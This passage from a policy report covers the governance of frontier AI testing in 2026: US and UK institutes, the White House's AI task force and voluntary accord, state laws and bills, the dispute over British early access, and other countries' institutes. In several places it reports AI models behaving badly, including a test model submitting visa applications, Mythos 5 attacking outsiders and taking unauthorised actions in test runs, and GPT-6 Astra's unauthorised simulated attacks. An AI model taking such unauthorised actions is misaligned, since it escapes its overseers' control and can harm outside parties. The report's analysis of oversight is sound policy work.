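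The other reading is that the centre had little influence to lose. It had no named role in the June order, and its budget had not grown. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon's government contact for its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Staff working for Kratsios and Cairncross could get their results to decision-makers, and some observers told the Associated Press that the move might also bring more funding.

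The critics' case is stronger so far, though the centre's independence was already limited. It has always belonged to a department run by a member of the president's cabinet, who could rename it and rewrite its mission at will. The main protection for its findings was that it published them in enough detail for others to check. Reporting to the White House would therefore be less worrying if the centre also published its results. The hoped-for benefits have yet to appear, since nobody has announced a larger budget or a permanent director. Three officials could also gain influence while the office they left loses its most experienced people.

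By then, the White House was also handling access to models directly, for example by asking American companies to hold new ones back from Britain.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump has called the accord "morally binding" and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

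Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the government's work on AI. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, would head it. Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson is a vice chair along with Emil Michael, a senior defence official, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

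In its first action, the Force ordered AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their systems and fix it immediately. An Anthropic test model prompted the order by submitting visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the order a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action".

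It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored them. A task force can't fine anyone on its own authority. Ferguson's Federal Trade Commission can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, so a developer that promised to report incidents and then hid them might be at risk. The commission would have to prove under an old consumer protection law that the developer had misled the public, and a company that had made no such promise would be safer.

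The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should deal with AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the Force's leaders divided the work. Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. The Force also asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

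The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed some, in a meeting that Semafor first reported. Semafor thought that it "adds heft to the agreement", in a passage that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives the deadlines from the White House's statement:

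| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

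The accord is easier to check because it sets dates. By early January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, though it will be much harder to tell whether the audits are any good. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit or fully implementing the safety controls, and that a company that misses a date faces no clear penalty. The controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", which nobody has defined.

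Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor. Public companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to detailed standards and can lose their licence for bad work. Auditors of AI models do not yet have comparable standards or licensing. The US centre would be an obvious body to write such standards, given its mission and its work on evaluation methods, but it has no task under any of the deadlines. The Force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

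### What the law requires now

No federal statute requires a developer to have a frontier model tested before release. The federal government can use older powers against a particular company, and in June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic by letter. But general duties for frontier developers come mainly from the states.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the main example. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes their assessment of those risks.

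The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It is a useful comparison with the Force's October order because it specifies what counts as an incident, who must be told, how soon, and the maximum penalty. That penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above the threshold. The fine alone is little deterrent, though a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

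California's law is mainly about disclosure. It doesn't require developers to let outsiders test a model, and it gives the state no power to stop a release. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state laws of this kind. An executive order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and refer them to a litigation task force at the Justice Department. The department was also to write rules that could deny states with such laws some of their federal broadband funding. After the department had identified the laws, the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. The department's review was overdue by late April 2026, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so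 California's remains in force unless Congress or a court overrides it.

### What Congress might change

Several proposals in Congress would give the federal government powers the centre lacks. Two appeared in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes both. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a bill from six House members of both parties would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, which would address one of the accord's main weaknesses, that a company can hire whichever auditor it likes.

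Three broader proposals followed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news outlet Transformer published in December 2026, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

| Proposal | Who is behind it | Distinctive features |
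|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

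Suppose again that a company suspects its new model could help hackers. Today it can show the model to the US centre, the NSA or neither, and release it when it likes. If the company is large enough, California will require it to publish what it knows about the catastrophic risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal regulator could block the model if it found it dangerous, but the company would have no federal safety standard to meet beforehand. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait for approval, so a delay in testing would delay the release, whereas now the company can release the model before testing is finished. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be on site and might have noticed the problem before the company reported it.

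All three would need far more testing capacity than the centre has now. A regulator that must approve every advanced model can't operate on $10 million a year with an acting director. If it is slow or makes mistakes, developers will have a good argument for abolishing it. Being in the Commerce Department would let it use the centre's staff and methods, but would also put it under the same secretary as the centre.

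None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so in mid-2028 at the earliest.

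## The 2026 dispute over British testing of American models

In September 2026 the UK institute lost early access to some of the most capable American models, and it reportedly regained that access in October. Because Britain and the United States are close allies whose institutes agreed in 2024 to work together, the episode is a good test of how durable voluntary cooperation is.

### Mythos 5.1 goes only to American organisations

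Anthropic launched a new model in two versions on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users only. The company said they had the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released. It had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cyber tests. Independent testing would have been especially useful for such a model.

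The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to give access to more partners, including foreign ones.

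Anthropic did not say why it had left the institute out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the decision to Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders during the institute's July tests.

Pressure from Washington is a more likely explanation. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a July CNBC report that the administration now had to approve the organisations in Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's unnamed sources disputed this. Anthropic also knew that the government could restrict access to a model if it objected to the release. In June the government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over concerns that people could get round the models' safeguards.

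The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. At that point the problem seemed to involve only one developer, since the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only government to review frontier models.

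### The White House's request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

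The senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This concern is reasonable because a model that is very good at finding software flaws may find some in American networks, and each group that has it before those flaws are fixed is another place it could leak from.

This argument supports a short delay better than a long one, though, because waiting for the Americans to finish could use up all the time before release. Under the June executive order, US agencies can have a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. Suppose a company plans that release for 31 October and gives the agencies the model on 1 October. If the agencies take the full 30 days and British testers have to wait for them, the British will start on the day the partners get the model, too late for any problems they find to be fixed before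 then. British testers would lose no time if both countries tested simultaneously.

The official also said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The institute's work on Astra seems to contradict the second claim, unless US agencies had already finished reviewing that model. Outsiders can't check, because the administration has not published its testing framework.

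Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, but OpenAI's response is less clear. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

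### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. The newspaper said the institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies in the original request did not immediately respond to Reuters (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

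Butcher also writes that the White House's order led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had withheld that model more than three weeks before Politico's story, so the claim can be right only if the government had privately made an earlier request. The official's remark about a standing policy makes that plausible, but neither the company nor either government has confirmed it.

The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The request and its withdrawal may both have come before the stories about them. For Anthropic's most capable model, the gap began by 1 September, so it lasted nearly six weeks if access returned on the day of the Telegraph's report.

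| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The institute did not have Mythos 5.1 | Its director, by name; Anthropic said only US organisations had the model |
| The White House asked two companies to hold models back | An unnamed US official and an unnamed British official |
| The request was the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | Press reports only |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph; no immediate comment from the White House or the companies |
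| The institute later tested an unreleased Anthropic model | The institute's own published results |

### What the institute could still test

The institute could still test any model on general release, including Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. For some purposes the public version is the better one to test, because an attacker would also have to get past its safeguards.

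But Fable 5.1 is a poor substitute when testers want to measure dangerous abilities. If it fails to complete a simulated cyberattack, they may not know whether the model lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. Any weakness they find is also in a product people are already using.

AISI kept publishing during the dispute. On 28 September it reported on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. It could still study open-weight models. In late October it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

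The institute also lost less because of its own problems. Its riskiest cyber tests were paused until about 1 October, so it could not have run them on Mythos 5.1 before the launch even if Anthropic had handed over the model in August. It could have run others, such as tests of whether the model would sabotage a project.

Access has since resumed for at least one important model. AISI's 2 December report on monitoring includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 tested with safeguards off, the kind of access the institute had lacked for Mythos 5.1. The evidence that access to OpenAI's models has resumed is weaker. The research behind the report also covers GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI released that model before the White House's request became public, and the undisclosed developer of DERWENT may be another company.

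It is also unclear whether US agencies still test new models first. The institute could have received Mythos 5.2 at the same time as those agencies or only after they had finished testing it. Press reports of the reversal mention no conditions.

### Two permissions, neither of them guaranteed

Before September, the institute's main weakness appeared to be that a developer could refuse to cooperate. The dispute showed that a developer's willingness is not enough, because its home government can also object and may not need a legal order to get its way. After the June export ban, a request from the White House carried an implied threat. Britain had no comparable leverage over developers.

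In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a partnership, agreeing to test models jointly and, as AISI describes it, "share model access". They ran joint tests later that year, and in July 2026 the UK institute and the US centre jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The interruption came two months later despite this cooperation.

One reason is that the agreement was between two technical bodies, while the request came from a White House office that had not signed it and that in practice ranks well above the US centre. Even if the centre had remained fully committed to the partnership, it could not have overruled the National Cyber Director.

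A more optimistic reading is that the system worked. Within two and a half weeks of the story breaking, a junior British minister had reportedly persuaded the White House to back down, without a treaty or any public concession. The Americans had good reason to restore access, since the institute gives them a second set of expert results at British expense. The institute's relations with Anthropic also seem to have survived. On 23 October, the two published separate analyses of the July incident, and Anthropic's confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 test runs. Work on these analyses probably continued while the White House's request was in force.

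This reading is right about how much both sides value the cooperation. The American government would have had little reason to reverse itself so soon if it saw no benefit in British testing. But lobbying may not fully explain the reversal. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new task force had said that developers must report security incidents, and The Straits Times described the reversal as part of a softer American position on AI safety. If so, Britain benefited from a change in American policy that could later be reversed.

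The reversal was quick, but it came too late for the institute to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The same is true of the three models from 22 September, if Kelly is right that the request covered them. Developers now release models so often that an interruption of a few weeks can span several releases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, which seems right even though access has returned.

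### Would a law or a treaty have helped?

A British law requiring developers to give the institute every frontier model two weeks before offering it in Britain would have made it easier for Anthropic to turn down a voluntary request from the White House, because the company could have cited its legal duty to share the model. But if the White House had responded with export controls, as it did in June, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments. It would probably have delayed the model's British release, leaving both British users and the institute without it.

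The wording of such a law would also affect which models it covered. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty that applied to products on sale in Britain would not have covered it, but one that applied to the underlying model could have done so through Fable 5.1. The EU already has legal powers to demand access to general-purpose AI models, but the British institute cannot use them.

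A treaty would deal more directly with the cause because it would bind the American government, but it would be much harder to get. Trump prefers to let American developers police themselves, and the US Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds majority. Governments usually insist on exceptions for national security, which was the reason the White House gave in September. A treaty with a broad national security exception might have changed nothing. The treaty would need a specific limit, for example that British testers get each model no more than seven days after American testers do.

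Under a mutual recognition agreement, each country would accept the other's test results, as countries already do for some manufactured goods. This would meet the American security concern, since an unreleased model would never have to leave the United States, but it could leave Britain worse off. The US centre is much smaller than the UK institute and publishes less than it used to, so Britain would be relying on tests it might not be able to examine. The White House could also cite the agreement as a reason British testers no longer needed the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute's independence from both AI superpowers makes it well placed to be an honest broker, and it would lose some of that independence by adopting American findings.

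Joint testing from the first day looks like the best remedy for what went wrong. British staff could work alongside Americans at a secure site in the United States, so the US government would learn about any threat to its networks as soon as Britain did. The two institutes already know how to run joint tests. They would still need a commitment from the White House, because the 2024 partnership showed that a promise from the American institute was not enough.

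The British government's plans since the reversal do not directly address access to the models. Butcher reports that ministers want to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to impose stricter rules on operators of critical infrastructure for reporting AI-related breaches. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has also promised to pursue common international safety standards during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but the models in this dispute came from American companies.

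## How other countries have built their institutes

Few other governments had early access to American models that they could have lost in September 2026. Other countries' institutes are mostly smaller and younger than the British one, and they take three main forms: an office inside a ministry or public agency, a centre at a university, and a coordinating body that draws on existing laboratories. An office has its own staff and can test models if it has enough people. A coordinating body is cheaper and quicker to start, but the people who do its work have other employers and duties.

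| Country | Year | Host | Budget or staff | Main work | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | Evaluation guides and tools | Government decision |
| South Korea | 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | 6 technical evaluators | Model tests, Korean-language benchmarks | AI Basic Act, Article 12 |
| Australia | 2025 | Industry department | A$29.9 million | Monitoring, testing, advice to regulators | Government decision |
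| Germany | 2026 | Two federal agencies, for now | Undecided | Risk assessments for the government | National Security Council decision |
| Singapore | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre | Research on testing, tools | Government designation |
| Canada | 2024 | Industry ministry, with two research bodies | C$50 million over five years | Safety research | Government decision |
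| France | 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | – | Coordinating four public bodies | Government decision |
| India | 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | – | Research at universities | Government programme |
| Kenya | 2024 | National government | – | Taking part in the network | None of its own |
| China | 2025 | Network centred on Tsinghua University | – | Representing China abroad | Unclear |

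The dates are approximate because some governments announced an institute long before it opened. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* places Canada's institute before the Seoul summit of May 2024, but the institute did not open until that November. Australia's date is when the government announced its institute, and Kenya's is the year the country joined the international network.

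### Offices in ministries and agencies

Japan's government opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside a public agency that already worked on computer security. In *JAI-Trust* (村上, 2026), a presentation about a project to build Japanese safety benchmarks, the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, said its purpose was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The institute's roles include both preventing harm to the public and making Japanese industry more competitive.

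Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) mostly produces guides and tools for companies. According to its *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, in fiscal 2025 its staff extended their evaluation guide to models that handle more than text. They also added detailed procedures to their guide on red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, and released a testing tool and datasets as open-source software. A Japanese insurer, for example, can use the guides and the tool to check its customer chatbot without showing the institute anything.

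In May 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) signed a memorandum with OpenAI. AISI Japan's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) describes it as an agreement to "exchange views" on safety in particular industries and to explore cooperation on evaluation and cybersecurity, which is much less than access to an unreleased model.

Australia belonged to the international network for a year before it announced an institute, in November 2025. The government put the institute in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and asked it to test new systems, monitor risks and advise ministers and regulators on gaps in the law. A week later, the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws and dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards. Because Australia has no AI statute, regulators of medicines, consumer goods and privacy each have to work out how older laws apply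 to AI, and a technical adviser could help them.

According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Kenya was the last country to join the network before its first meeting in November 2024. Kenya had no separate institute at the time. It seems to be included on lists of institutes more because of that membership than because of any testing.

### Singapore's university centre

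In May 2024 the Singapore government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The centre had existed since 2022, with S$50 million of public money for research on technologies such as privacy protection, so the institute started with researchers and a budget. The centre works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and also promotes the digital industry.

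Much of Singapore's influence comes from free software. In 2022 IMDA released AI Verify, which companies can use to test their own AI systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. A later tool, Project Moonshot, offers similar testing for language models. The user connects a model or an application built on one, chooses benchmarks and gets a score for each. The user can also send the same hostile prompts to several models and compare the answers. Neither tool certifies that a system is safe.

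These tools suit a country whose companies mostly buy models from abroad. A bank in Singapore can check whether its chatbot reveals customers' account details, even though it can't change how an American company trained the model. That depends on the instructions the bank wrote and the databases it connected, which a test of the model alone wouldn't cover. In 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the tools, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

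Singapore also works through partnerships. In late 2024 IMDA brought together participants from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. Such an exercise needs people who recognise local stereotypes, and it works on models that are already public. The weakness of voluntary tools is that careful companies are the most likely to use them. A firm that suspects a bad result can choose not to run the software, or run it and not disclose the result.

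### Canada, France and India build on existing laboratories

Canada's institute has an office in the industry ministry, but most of its research happens elsewhere. The National Research Council, a federal agency, carries out projects that the government chooses, and CIFAR, a research charity, funds work by independent academics. The institute's budget of C$50 million over five years can pay for a good deal of university research but not for a testing operation as large as Britain's.

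France set up its national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) without creating a new legal body. The institute joins four public organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of government data scientists who study digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and security steers it with the economy ministry. The members already had relevant skills. A laboratory that tests medical devices or measuring instruments, for instance, knows how to write a test that others can repeat.

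In January 2025, India's IT ministry chose a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which a central office coordinates research at universities and other institutions. The projects, which include detecting deepfakes and reducing bias, address harms that people in India already face.

Coordinating bodies that rely on member laboratories avoid the duplication for which separate institutes are often criticized, but they can leave nobody clearly responsible for answering quickly. If a minister asks whether a new model is dangerous, a body with its own testers can start work that day, while a coordinating body must first find a member laboratory with staff available.

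### South Korea and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 as an affiliate of ETRI, a state-funded electronics laboratory under the science ministry. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed around it the same day. The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, said "We are not a regulatory agency" in Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

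A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Article 12 provides for an AI safety institute to analyse risks and cooperate with others. The institute's basis in statute, which the UK institute lacks, should make it harder for a later government to abolish, but gives it no authority over companies. The science ministry can investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines.

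What the Act requires of a company depends on what it offers. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes these duties:

- Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so in advance and label its output. Labels on deepfakes must be clear to a human viewer.
- Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as hiring, lending and health care, must have plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. They must also put people in charge of supervising the system and keep records for five years.
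- Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for managing them, and report the results to the science minister.

South Korea's duty on the largest models comes closest to the work of an AI safety institute, but it may apply to very few models. A model qualifies only if its training used at least 10^26 computing operations, it applies cutting-edge technology, and it is likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. California's law uses the same computing figure, but in South Korea a developer above that figure could still argue that its model doesn't meet the condition about rights.

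Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials described these safety duties as a world first. That may be right for a single country, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply nearly six months earlier.

Enforcement has been light so far. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. The maximum administrative fine is KRW 30 million, or roughly $20,000, about one-fiftieth of the maximum for a single violation in California. Staff are also scarce. The Korean press report *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* (최, 2026) found that all eight people handling high-impact AI at the National Information Society Agency, which supports that part of the law, also had other jobs there.

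The Act requires large foreign providers without a Korean office to appoint a representative in the country, for instance if more than a million Koreans use their AI services on an average day. This gives the ministry someone to send orders to, which the institute could not have arranged alone. The ministry also receives developers' risk reports, but it will need technical help to judge their quality, and the institute is the obvious place to find it.

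In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF proposed giving South Korea's institute a larger role. It argued that computing power is a poor predictor of risk and that lawmakers should drop it as a criterion. It also called for amending Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. This would direct the institute's work towards real uses in places such as hospitals and banks, though evaluation at that stage would come too late for open-weight models.

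The institute has tested many models without such an amendment. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (ZDNet Korea, 2026) reports that it evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. For almost all of them, it published only the model's name and a list of what it had tested. People in the industry thought the institute was reluctant to expose the gap between foreign models and those the government was paying Korean companies to build.

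In June 2026 the institute changed course and released its first detailed report, which covered a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak sensitive data. Kim said the institute would publish as much as possible from then on, unless a company refused. That exception could be large. Even the June report identified the models only as A, B and C, so customers could not use it to choose among them.

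Money and staff are the tighter limits on South Korea's institute. Data that a lawmaker released in September showed that only six people there did technical evaluation, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (이데일리, 2026). The British figure may count staff more broadly, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타* (이데일리, 2026) reports that the government's 2027 budget sets aside KRW 27.4 billion for AI safety and trust, less than 0.5% of the more than KRW 6 trillion for AI performance and infrastructure. The ministry promised a safety plan for December 2026.

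### Germany's choice between a narrow and a broad institute

Germany endorsed the plan for a network of institutes at Seoul in May 2024 but did not decide to build its own until 8 June 2026. By then the country was debating whether criminals could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against its banks. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, wanted experts who could quickly test such models and advise the government, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

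The main dispute is about the German institute's scope. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants it to concentrate on frontier models and national security. *Germany's AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (Euro Security, 2026) reports Bitkom's argument that the government needs reliable technical knowledge to make security decisions. Researchers at DFKI, a German AI research centre, want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in employment, health care, public services and policing. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes these as two ideas of the institute, one a specialist laboratory and the other a public body that examines AI's effects on society.

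Supporters of the narrow version point out that Germany already has authorities for data protection, consumer rights and labour law. Developers may also be more willing to share an unreleased model with a body that studies only severe threats. Bitkom's members have an interest in avoiding another critic of their products, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The case for the broad version is that most Germans are far more likely to encounter AI in a job application than in an attack on a power station, and that existing authorities may lack people who can test a model.

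An institute's size probably matters more than the wording of its mandate. Britain's is large enough to study both severe threats and effects on society. A German team of ten could not study both well, so it would be better off starting with one.

The German government announced on 31 August that its institute would start in Berlin. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the first phase as a "virtual" institute that uses existing staff at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) for security and at the Federal Network Agency for safety. In a second phase, the institute is to grow and cover more subjects, including AI's opportunities. The government had not settled the institute's budget, legal form or permanent location. Outside proposals for the budget range from EUR 60 million to at least EUR 75 million a year, similar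 to Britain's.

Pralle and colleagues favour a company owned by the federal government, because a special law could let it pay more than the civil service does and carry money over between years. Germany already runs its agency for disruptive innovation this way. Parliament would have to grant these freedoms, since setting up a company would not be enough.

A harder problem is that both host agencies are regulators. The Network Agency is central to Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act, so a developer might fear that anything it shows the institute could end up in an enforcement case. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer. Wählisch has the opposite worry, that good research could change nothing without a formal route from a test result to an authority that can act.

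Both are right about the danger they describe, and completely separating testers from regulators would leave Germany with Britain's main weakness. One compromise would be to keep ordinary results confidential but define in advance a few severe findings that the institute must report, such as a working method for attacking power grids. Developers would then know what they risked by handing over a model.

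### China's association

China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. The founders of the international network had left China out, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the new body as an attempt to be included in international discussions.

The association is a coalition whose members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. In Chinese it is called a research network, which is more accurate than "association" or "institute". Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

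China's institute differs from the British and American bodies mainly in its role. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions, and saw few signs that it would test models itself. Some of its members do run tests, including on whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. A foreign institute that wanted Chinese test results would therefore have to get them from a member laboratory.

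Singer and colleagues think this form suits the Chinese government because the government doesn't have to choose one organisation as the national authority, and Chinese developers face no new burden. The association's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the exact relationship is ambiguous, so foreigners can't tell whether an agreement with the association would commit anyone in the government.

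The association is more focused on catastrophic risks than many newer institutes. Several of its experts had warned about such risks for years, and it gives them a recognised platform for advising officials. Singer and colleagues saw signs in a speech by President Xi Jinping that the group might be influencing China's leaders. But they thought the government supported the association largely because it wanted to take part in international discussions, so the speech is weak evidence that Chinese developers will face stricter testing.

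### What the institutes have in common

The best-known comparison is *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, supported by research, standards and cooperation. The study noted criticism that such bodies might be too specialised or might duplicate existing ones.

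By 2026 only part of this description still fits most institutes:

| Feature in 2024 | Where it holds in 2026 | Where it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Part of government | Japan, South Korea, Australia, Germany | Singapore's is at a university; China's has an unclear status |
| Technical | Britain, the United States, South Korea, Singapore | China's mainly represents; Germany's is still starting |
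| Clear mandate on safety | Britain, for severe risks | Japan's and America's also promote industry; Germany's scope is open |
| No regulatory power | All the national institutes above | The EU AI Office, which sometimes appears on the same lists |

Of the features the institutes first shared, their lack of regulatory power has changed least, but the line between institute and regulator is less clear than it was. South Korea's institute answers to the ministry that enforces the AI Basic Act, and two regulators supply the staff for Germany's. An institute with no powers of its own can still make a developer cautious because of its ties to regulators.

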